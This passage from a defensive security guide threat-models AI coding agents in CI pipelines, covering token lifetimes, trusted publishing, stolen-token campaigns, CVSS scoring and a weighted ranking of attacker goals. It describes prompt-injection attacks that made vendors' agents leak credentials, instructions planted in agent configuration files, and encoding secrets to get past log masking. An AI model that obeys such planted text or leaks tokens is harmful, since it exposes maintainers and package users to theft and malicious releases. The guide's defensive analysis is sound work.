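| AWS role session | 1 hour by default, adjustable from 15 minutes to 12 hours | An identity that AWS allows to use the role |
| Model API key | Usually until someone revokes it | Control of the provider account |
| Publish token issued through OIDC | Minutes (15 on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages) | Control of the approved workflow |

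The lifetimes of personal and user tokens come from GitHub, and Microsoft's *Identify supported Access Tokens* gives the one-hour limit for installation tokens. These limits can change. For example, an npm publish token could last indefinitely until 2025. Anyone filling in this column should therefore check the issuer's current documentation and then the token's own settings.

Classic personal access tokens have the worst combination of lifetime and reach in the table. They can last indefinitely, and according to GitHub, each one reaches all of its owner's personal repositories and every repository the owner can access in their organizations. A fine-grained token can cover less, but it can also last indefinitely. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that an organization can prevent its members from choosing an unlimited lifetime by setting a maximum.

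GitHub also revokes tokens early if it finds them in public repositories, and it removes personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, according to its *Token expiration and revocation*. Both rules help with accidents, but an agent could probably avoid the first by encoding a token before leaking it, and a thief could presumably avoid the second by continuing to use the token.

### Publishing without a stored token

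A project can avoid storing a publish token at all. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another, and package registries use it for trusted publishing:

1. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, it asks GitHub for a signed statement that identifies the repository, workflow and branch.
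3. The registry checks the signature and compares those details with what the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, the registry issues a token that works only for a short time, and the workflow uses it to publish.

No publish token exists between releases, so neither a triage agent on another runner nor a developer's laptop can leak one. This is a much larger improvement than cutting a stored token's lifetime from 90 days to 30, because the attacker has to be in the publishing job while the token exists.

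To get the full benefit, the maintainer has to disable publishing with stored tokens, which Cline apparently hadn't done. The project should also allow only the release job to request GitHub's signed statement, since a triage workflow doesn't need that permission.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many leaked secrets remain usable for years. GitGuardian, which scans public code for secrets, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid secrets it had found in public GitHub repositories in 2022 still worked. After more than two years, those secrets had neither expired nor been revoked.

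Only about 9% of the secrets in the survey of MCP configuration files were valid. This is consistent with GitGuardian's 70%, which covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first found them. The survey's total probably also includes sample values and secrets that had already expired. A maintainer who finds a once-working key in an old commit should go by the higher figure and assume that the key still works.

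Attacks also show that old tokens remain useful to attackers. Datadog Security Labs' *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration* describes a campaign that used stolen tokens between late December 2025 and early January 2026. Some such campaigns use tokens their owners posted by accident, and others use tokens from compromised machines.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz traced some of the tokens used in a campaign called Gheist to a compromise of Trivy in March. The campaign began on 15 September (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026, *Gheist*), so some tokens apparently still worked about six months after they were stolen. With a 90-day limit, even a token issued on the last day of March would have expired by the end of June, eleven weeks before the campaign began.

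The same research found that 57 accounts from Gheist's first phase had also been victims of Megalodon, a campaign in May. Either the account owners had not fully removed the attackers' access or someone had stolen their credentials again. These cases can't show what share of stolen tokens stay valid that long, because tokens that expired before Gheist don't appear in the Gheist data.

Thieves sometimes act much faster. The Megalodon attack hit 5,561 repositories in six hours, according to Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours*. But the credentials may not have been newly stolen. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock matched 331 of the affected usernames, about a third, to computers infected with infostealers, which are programs that copy saved passwords and tokens. The owners may have had days or months to revoke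 those credentials before the attack.

A token's age when someone uses it doesn't determine how fast the attack is. A 90-day limit on token lifetime helps against an attacker with a collection of old tokens, but not against one who steals a new token and runs a script the same afternoon.

### Gheist and the other autumn campaigns

Gheist shows how a single stolen developer token can lead to many other credentials. By late October, McCarthy and Ramati had recovered more than 13,500 branches that the attackers had planted through more than 850 compromised accounts.

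The attackers' program finds every repository that each stolen token can open. It creates a branch in each one and adds a workflow that prints the repository's secrets to its log, encoded to get past GitHub's masking. The program then downloads the log through GitHub, so a firewall wouldn't help, and deletes the run seconds later.

The workflow gives its job token no permissions, and the token expires in minutes. The attackers don't need it because they want the stored secrets that the same job can read. Some of these secrets belong to deployment environments, the settings a project uses to put software into service, and can give access to live systems.

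GitHub stopped the attack in public repositories. Since 28 July, it has held workflow runs that look malicious until a collaborator approves them, and every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. The hold didn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version companies run on their own machines, so the attackers' workflows ran there.

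In some large organizations, the program then switched between the tokens of several people and automation accounts within minutes and copied private repositories, according to *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026). Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organization to list the secrets it stored with AWS. Wiz does not say where those cloud credentials came from, so they may not have come from the workflow logs.

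Several groups were using the same compromised accounts. On 6 October, 391 accounts renamed about 1,461 repositories to advertise pirated software. On 18 October, 25 of the Gheist accounts each created a repository, apparently to get free computing time, all within nine minutes. Asking what the original thief wanted is not very useful once a token has circulated like this. The threat model has to include the goals of anyone who might buy or share it.

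Smith covers Gheist alongside Testmetest, a separate campaign that also relied on stolen developer credentials. He lists AI coding assistant configurations among the weak points the two campaigns exposed. Neither campaign needed to trick an agent to get started, but an agent that leaks a developer's token would give such attackers the kind of credential they rely on.

Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) reports that GhostAction, another campaign active in October, had previously taken secrets from workflows but now also searched source code and past versions for cloud and AI credentials. On 19 October, one version of Gheist's program also began searching self-hosted runners for 31 kinds of token, including keys for Anthropic and other AI providers, but bugs prevented that search from collecting everything it looked for.

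The largest of these campaigns began on 10 November. The security company Aikido, cited in *wfx-loot* (Bailey, 2026), counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories in which the attackers opened a harmless-looking pull request. A program that steals secrets then ran in at least 1,835 of those repositories, or about 3%. The attackers reversed their change and deleted the run within about a minute.

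Attackers who delete the evidence can use a stolen credential for longer, because maintainers can't revoke it if they don't know about the theft. Someone who looks at the repository an hour after one of these attacks may see a normal branch and no suspicious runs. For Gheist, better places to look are GitHub's audit log, which records the deletions, and the cloud provider's log, which the attackers can't edit with a GitHub token. For wfx-loot, Bailey recommends searching for a pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" and treating the secrets as stolen if one turns up.

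### Where short lifetimes don't help

These campaigns depended on tokens that kept working long after the theft, which is a strong argument for shorter lifetimes. An attacker can still avoid the time limit in several ways, so short-lived credentials do not solve credential theft, although some security advice treats them as a solution.

An attacker who acts inside the job always has working credentials. GitGuardian describes a case from April 2026 in which an automated update pulled in a compromised copy of KICS, a security scanner. The malicious code ran inside the victim's workflow with access to the repository's secrets. A ten-minute expiry on every secret would have made little difference, because the code could have used them all immediately.

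An attacker can also get around the limit by stealing a credential used to obtain new tokens. According to GitHub, an eight-hour GitHub App user token comes with a refresh token, which the app exchanges for a replacement. fnox, a tool that manages secrets, uses an app's private key to obtain one-hour installation tokens, according to its *GitHub App* documentation. A thief with the key could get a new token every hour until someone revoked the key. The correct lifetime for the threat model is therefore the key's, even if the only token the agent uses lasts an hour.

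Permission to run a workflow can work in much the same way. In the private repositories that Gheist reached, pushing a new branch also started the organizations' own workflows. AWS's logs show those workflows taking on cloud roles, which means AWS issued fresh credentials to runs on a branch the thief had created. McCarthy and Ramati mention this as proof that the workflows ran, not as the way the attackers got into the cloud accounts. It also shows that the roles accepted runs from at least this branch, and perhaps from any branch. An attacker who edited one of these workflows on the planted branch could probably have received the cloud credentials directly. Limiting each role to the main branch would prevent that, provided the attacker couldn't push to the main branch.

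Rotation can fail for the same reason when an attacker has planted instructions for later runs. In Megalodon, the attackers left dormant workflows in many repositories and could start them remotely. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine warns that as long as such a workflow remains, "every rotation hands the attacker a fresh set".

Shortening a credential's lifetime can't stop the many attacks that take only seconds, because the credential has to last at least as long as the legitimate job that needs it. Tests and builds take minutes, and an agent may need an hour for a difficult task, but a script can copy a repository's secrets in less time than it takes to install the project's packages. A project can reduce the risk by issuing a powerful token only for the final step, in a separate job that doesn't read strangers' text, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows do with their write permissions.

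Short lifetimes are still worthwhile because they eliminate the large supply of old tokens that campaigns like Gheist rely on. They also limit the harm from leaks that nobody notices, which revocation can't do. But they work best against attackers who are slow, disorganized or dependent on other people's stolen data, so a threat model should also include attackers who are none of these.

### How attackers may adapt

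Shorter lifetimes reduce the value of a stolen credential but barely change the value of a hijacked session or a malicious merge. An attacker who can choose among these therefore has a reason to switch away from stealing credentials.

Suppose an attacker who wants to publish a malicious release has a 30% chance of stealing the project's publish token through its triage agent, or a 10% chance of getting code into its release job. These numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. If the token lasts 90 days, theft is the better choice, because the attacker can almost certainly use the token before it expires. If the token expires four minutes after the theft, an attacker who checks for stolen tokens once an hour can use it about 7% of the time. This reduces the chance of success from 30% to 2%, which is a fifth of the chance through the release job.

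A fast script would bring the theft route back to almost 30%. With OIDC publishing, even a fast script doesn't help, because the triage runner has no publish token to steal. The attacker has to run code in the release job, where they can publish immediately, so they have little reason to copy the token for later use.

An attacker who gets malicious code merged into the main branch doesn't need to steal credentials and can wait for the project to release the code with its own valid token. Something similar happened to Tiledesk, which makes customer-support software, after Megalodon's attackers used stolen credentials to change its repositories. Hackread reports that the main developer didn't notice and published seven infected versions to npm between 19 and 21 May. The attackers never needed Tiledesk's publish token, so a shorter lifetime for that token would not have stopped any of the seven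 releases.

Some attackers are already targeting agent sessions. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a worm that plants files in repositories so that its program runs when a developer opens the project. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, hooks run the program at the start of each session. TrapDoor stole credentials and also planted instructions in CLAUDE.md, and the malicious extension from the Trivy attack contained code to collect sensitive information using AI agents on the victim's machine. Each method gives the attacker access to whatever credentials the developer has at the time, including ones issued that morning.

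The biggest campaigns of autumn 2026 used stolen tokens, probably because so many long-lived ones were available. TrapDoor used both stolen tokens and hijacked sessions, but no published case shows an attacker choosing a hijacked session because a token would have expired too soon. A shift from token theft to session hijacking is still a prediction about what will happen as more projects adopt short-lived credentials. It will probably be uneven, since an attacker can move on to another project that still has a classic personal access token on its runner.

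A project that adopts OIDC publishing should keep "malicious release" in its threat model. It can remove the route through a stolen publish token once the registry refuses such tokens, but the routes through the release job and the main branch remain, and someone should check how much harder they are than using a stolen token. If the triage agent can still write to a cache that the release job reads, or if its approval counts toward a merge, the attack may not take much longer than before.

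## Ranking the goals by severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores vulnerabilities rather than attackers' goals, so a CVSS score isn't enough to decide which goal to deal with first. Many teams start from CVSS because published flaws often come with a score between 0 and 10. But the same flaw in a triage agent might let one attacker steal a publish token and another close a rival's bug report. The flaw has one score, although stealing the token could harm everyone who installs the package and closing the report might only waste a maintainer's afternoon. An attacker who buys a stolen publish token can also release malware without using any flaw that CVSS could score.

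### What CVSS measures

FIRST, a US non-profit that helps security incident response teams, published the version 4 specification of its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* in 2023. Every score starts from base metrics, five for how easily someone can exploit a flaw and six for the harm. Three of the harm metrics apply to the vulnerable system, which is the software with the flaw, and three to subsequent systems, which are any others the attack harms. Each set covers confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone changes what they shouldn't) and availability (the system stops working).

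CVSS version 3 had a single set of harm metrics and a setting called Scope, which recorded whether the harm spread beyond the vulnerable system. Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023) explains that vendors found Scope unclear and scored flaws inconsistently, so version 4 replaced it with two sets of harm metrics, one for the vulnerable system and one for other affected systems. This suits coding agents because the runner is often a temporary machine that is easy to replace, but the credentials on it may give access to a repository or a package registry. An analyst can now rate the harm to the runner as low and the harm to the registry as high.

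The CVSS base score assumes a reasonable worst case. Users can adjust it with threat metrics, which record whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which describe their own setup. Vendors and public databases usually provide only the base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that this score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

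CVSS scores are also less exact than their decimal places suggest. The metrics allow about 15 million combinations, which FIRST's working group sorted into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets, and the group used their comparisons to rank them with Elo, the method used to rank chess players. Five members marked where they thought "critical", "high" and "medium" should begin, and the group averaged their answers. A 9.0 is therefore worse than a 4.5 in the experts' judgment, but not necessarily twice as bad, so sums and averages of CVSS scores aren't meaningful.

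FIRST also leaves out the number of customers affected, the money lost and the damage to a company's reputation. A flaw in a package with ten users can get the same score as one in a package with ten million.

Analysts also have to decide which consequences to count. FIRST tells them to count a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a web server leaks its administrator's password, they should count the leak but not what the attacker might do after logging in, unless they know the attacker can reach a login prompt. A leaked publish token is harder to judge because anyone on the internet can reach the package registry, so one careful analyst might count only the leak while another counts a malicious release made with the token.

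### The Gemini CLI flaw: 10.0 or 7.8

CVE-2026-12537 is a flaw in Gemini CLI that let an outsider's configuration file run code on the runner before the sandbox started. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) lists the values Google assigned. Each is the worst possible, so the score is 10.0. Google didn't give its reasons for each value there, so the reasons in the last column are inferences from the published descriptions of the flaw.

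| Metric | What it measures | Google's value | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network | A file in a pull request can come from anywhere |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must defeat a built-in protection | Low | Gemini CLI trusted the folder automatically |
| Attack requirements | Whether success depends on conditions such as timing | None | The file loaded every time |
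| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs first | None | Any GitHub account would do |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to take part | None | The workflow could start by itself |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High for all three | The attacker's code ran on the runner, outside the sandbox |
| Harm to subsequent systems | The same three | High for all three | Credentials on the runner could open other systems |

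Pillar Security's researchers demonstrated the kind of harm in the last row. According to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*, they used credentials stolen from a runner to start other workflows and then gained permission to change Gemini CLI's own code. Their attack apparently used a second weakness, which Google fixed at the same time.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same flaw at 10.0 under version 4 and 7.8 under version 3. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) gives it 10.0 under version 3.1, so the change of version doesn't explain the gap. The scorers disagreed about the attack. In Action1's *CVE-2026-12537*, the values behind the 7.8 include a local attack vector and required user interaction.

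Both readings are defensible. FIRST tells analysts to choose "local" when one system receives a malicious file over the network and passes it to another that has the flaw, as when a browser saves a document that a word processor then opens. A configuration file that is downloaded from GitHub and later read from disk by Gemini CLI fits that description. But in a workflow that starts on every pull request, nobody has to open anything, and a stranger can attack from anywhere. For a maintainer with such a workflow, Google's values describe the danger better. The difference also changes the severity label, since NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or above "critical".

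A project that never runs Gemini CLI unattended faces much less risk, because the flaw affects only unattended use. The base score doesn't reflect this, because CVSS assumes the software is in whatever configuration the attack needs and leaves users to adjust the score for their own setup.

Attacks also seem unlikely so far. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in June, although it judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) notes that the flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws. In mid-November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.2%, and only 11% of published flaws had a lower estimate. That figure comes from a general forecasting system for software flaws, which may miss attacks that happen entirely inside GitHub workflows. Even so, a project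 running a patched version has little reason to rank this flaw first just because it scored 10.0.

### Likelihood times impact, and ATT&CK

The oldest way to combine severity with probability is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss when both are real quantities. A malicious release with a 2% chance per year and $500,000 of harm has an expected loss of $10,000 a year, compared with $900 for a cost attack with a 90% chance and $1,000 of harm.

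Most teams don't have such figures, so they rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. The release might get 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the cost attack 5 and 1. Both products are 5, so the two goals look equal even though one expected loss is eleven times the other. This happens because the ratings show only an order, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. Expected loss can also mislead, because an average can hide a loss the project wouldn't survive.

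MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, groups techniques by the attacker's immediate purpose, or tactic, such as getting in, stealing credentials or staying in. It's useful for checking that a threat model hasn't missed a stage of an attack and for planning what to monitor, but it doesn't rank techniques or tactics by severity. Theft of a job token that expires in four minutes and theft of a 90-day publish token both count as "credential access". A compromised software package comes under "initial access" because it lets the attacker into the company that installs it, even though the same compromise is the worst outcome on the list for the library's maintainers.

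### What vendors paid for Comment and Control

Bounties are no better as a guide to severity. In the Comment and Control attacks, in which text on GitHub made three vendors' agents leak credentials, Anthropic gave the flaw in its review tool a CVSS score of 9.4 and paid $100. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500, according to SecurityWeek. Guan, who reported the flaws, lists no score for the other two, so the only report listed with a critical score earned the smallest bounty.

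Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". On that view, the harm could be critical, but only if someone used the tool in a way it wasn't built for. Guan answers that these workflows start automatically when a pull request arrives. The published accounts don't explain how Anthropic arrived at $100.

GitHub already knew of the weakness in its Copilot agent and at first said it wasn't "a significant security risk". It later paid because the report had "sparked some great internal discussions". A vendor may reasonably pay less for a report of a problem it already knows about, because it learns less, but a leaked token harms the user just as much either way.

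Scores are also missing for some of the flaws that Novee Security demonstrated in August. Underhill reports that Google scored its flaw at 10.0 and that Anthropic assigned a CVE identifier only after several patches, but gives neither a score nor an identifier for OpenAI's flaw. A ranking by CVSS score would put Google's flaw first and could not place OpenAI's, although planted instructions could have hijacked a more privileged run in OpenAI's case.

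### Behaviour that vendors don't consider a flaw

Some reports never get a severity score. When Mindgard reported that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI kept trusting a folder after its settings changed, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5" and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". Cursor had treated a very similar problem as a vulnerability, with a CVE identifier and a score of 7.2.

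The CVSS rules somewhat support the vendors' position. FIRST tells analysts to count only what an attacker gains from the flaw, and someone who can push to a trusted project can already change its tests and build scripts.

Mindgard replies that the trust prompt exists because people can't check every settings file each time they download changes. It also found that Codex already computed a fingerprint of a project's settings, so OpenAI had part of the fix in place. The attacker does seem to gain something under FIRST's rule, because the program starts before the developer has chosen to run any of the project's code.

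A maintainer doesn't have to settle this argument. If the vendor calls a problem "intended behaviour", the vendor won't fix it, and the project has to manage it alone. A list built from CVE identifiers or CVSS scores will leave the problem out, but a threat model that starts from attackers' goals will include it as a way to "run code on a maintainer's machine". The consequences are the same whether or not the vendor accepts responsibility.

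### Five criteria for ranking goals

Ranking attackers' goals requires criteria that CVSS lacks or leaves to the user. The five criteria below cover most of the differences between attacks on coding agents. Each gets a score from 1 to 4, except the last, which can also be 0.

| Score | People harmed | Undoing the harm | Time to detection | What the attacker needs | Usable window of a credential gained |
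|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The maintainers | Easy | Hours | A maintainer's credentials | Minutes |
| 2 | Dozens of contributors | Takes money or effort | A day or two | Approval from a human reviewer | Hours |
| 3 | Thousands of users | Only partly possible | Weeks | A GitHub account and an event they can't control | Days |
| 4 | Tens of thousands of users | Impossible | Months or longer | Only a GitHub account | Weeks or longer |

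A goal that gains the attacker no credential scores 0 for the usable window. This score means only that the attacker gets no further opportunities from the goal, which may still be harmful.

How often anyone attempts a goal belongs in a separate column, since a single combined number would hide which part had changed.

### A worked ranking

Suppose three volunteers maintain a public software library that tens of thousands of people install. New issues go to a triage agent, which has a shell and can edit issues. A coding agent starts when a maintainer assigns it an issue. It can create, change and delete side branches, but a human reviews every pull request before merging. The maintainers store a 90-day publish token as a secret and, to save time, pass all their secrets to every workflow. The token is therefore on the triage agent's runner, along with the model API key.

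The list omits theft of private code because the project has no private repositories. It also omits "stolen publish token" and "hijacked session" because they are routes to the goals below rather than goals themselves. A goal with several routes gets the score of its highest-scoring route.

The maintainers care most about the library's users, so they give the number of people harmed a weight of 4. Undoing the harm and what the attacker needs each have a weight of 2, and the other two criteria have a weight of 1 each. The highest possible total is 40. All the numbers are illustrative.

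| Goal | People (×4) | Undoing (×2) | Detection (×1) | Needs (×2) | Window (×1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a malicious release | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Plant a hidden weakness in the code | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Bury a report of a security flaw | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Use the model with a stolen key | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 23 |
| Run up the model bill | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
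| Delete side branches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 13 |

A malicious release ranks first because a stranger could open an issue, get the triage agent to leak the publish token, and have weeks to use it. Cline took about eight hours to replace the bad release of its command-line program, but a less obvious payload could take longer to notice, so detection gets a 2. The maintainers could withdraw the release but couldn't recover whatever it had stolen from users.

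A hidden weakness could harm just as many people and might go unnoticed for months. It ranks lower because the attacker has to get it past a human reviewer.

The triage agent's permission to edit issues, in the third row, is more dangerous than it looks. An attacker who gets the agent to close a genuine security report as a duplicate leaves thousands of users exposed until someone reopens the report. The attacker can do this only after someone else has found and reported a flaw.

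### Replacing the stored publish token

The maintainers now switch to trusted publishing, in which the release job gets a fresh credential for each run. They revoke the stored token and set the registry to refuse such tokens. An attacker can no longer get a publish token from the triage agent's runner. The best remaining way to publish a malicious release is to get a malicious change past a human reviewer. The change could then ship to users in the next release, or run inside the release job and get access to a credential that expires within minutes.

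| Goal | Needs | Window | Old total | New total | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a malicious release | 4 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 36 | 29 | 1 | 2 |
| Plant a hidden weakness in the code | 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 1 |

The other scores and the goals in third to sixth place stay the same. The top two have changed places, but only one point separates them, so the maintainers should treat them as equal. The seven-point drop matters more. It also shows that the maintainers should work on human review next, because an attacker pursuing either goal must now get past the same human reviewer. If the maintainers let a review agent's approval replace a human's, "Needs" might rise to 3 for both goals, and their totals would become 32 and 31.

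The malicious release's score stays at 36 until the old token stops working, however good the new release job is. Cline's old token still worked after the company revoked the wrong one.

### How far the order depends on the weights

A maintainer could choose weights other than 4, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The next table shows the three highest-ranked goals under other choices. The weights are listed in the order people, undoing, detection, needs and window.

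| Weights | With the stored token | With per-run credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 2, 1 (as above) | Malicious release 36, hidden weakness 30, buried report 25 | Hidden weakness 30, malicious release 29, buried report 25 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 (equal) | Malicious release 34, stolen model key 28, hidden weakness 26 | Stolen model key 28, hidden weakness 26, malicious release 24 |
| 2, 1, 1, 4, 2 (mostly ease) | Malicious release 37, stolen model key 31, hidden weakness and buried report 23 | Stolen model key 31, the other three 23 each |
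| 5, 3, 2, 0, 0 (only harm) | Hidden weakness 37, malicious release 33, buried report 27 | No change |

The model bill is fifth and the side branches are last in every case, so the maintainers can leave those two until later. The order at the top varies much more. After the token change, equal weights rank a stolen model key, which costs three volunteers some money, above malware that could reach tens of thousands of users. The key scores high because it is easy to steal and keeps working for weeks. Most maintainers would reject that order, which means they don't consider the five criteria equally important.

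The last row shows the opposite problem. If only harm counts, switching to trusted publishing achieves nothing, because a malicious release does the same damage however the attacker publishes it.

Four sets of weights are a small sample. There are 126 ways to divide ten points among the five criteria in whole numbers with at least one point each. With the stored token in place, a malicious release ranks first, with no tie, in 109 of them. The maintainers can therefore be fairly confident about removing the token first, even if they disagree about the weights.

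After the change, the stolen model key comes first in 70 of the 126 sets, the hidden weakness in 45 and the malicious release in one, with ties in the other ten. Only 32 of the sets count people harmed at least as much as every other criterion. Among those, the hidden weakness comes first in 20, the stolen key in five and the malicious release in one, with ties in the other six. What to fix second therefore depends partly on whose losses the maintainers think matter most, and they should write that decision down.

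The ranking also depends on the individual scores. If the maintainers decided that a buried report could harm tens of thousands of users instead of thousands, its total would rise from 25 to 29, the same as the malicious release after the token change. A gap of one or two points is therefore too small to establish that one goal is more severe than another.

When two goals rank close together, the effort of defending against each can sometimes decide which to address first. Keeping the model key out of the triage agent's reach might take an afternoon, while better review of every pull request takes effort for as long as the project exists. The quick job can reasonably come first even if the hidden weakness ranks higher, as long as the team doesn't keep postponing the harder one. The expected number of attacks can also help decide. A small project may see no attack this year, so it can put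 off a fix that takes a lot of work more safely than a famous project can.

### Checking a ranking

Someone who has to judge another team's ranking can start with these checks:

1. Every row names an outcome that harms someone, not a route such as "prompt injection" or "stolen token".
2. Each score has a reason that a reader can check, such as a setting, a test result or a published incident, with a date.
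3. CVSS scores appear only as evidence about particular flaws, with the version and the metric values. The team has checked whether each flaw affects its own setup.
4. The list includes behaviour that vendors have declined to fix.
5. The team tried other weights and recorded which goals changed places.
6. After each fix, the team rescored the routes that remained and confirmed that the old one no longer worked. For a revoked token, that means trying to use it.
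7. The goals at the top have a named person and a date for the next step.
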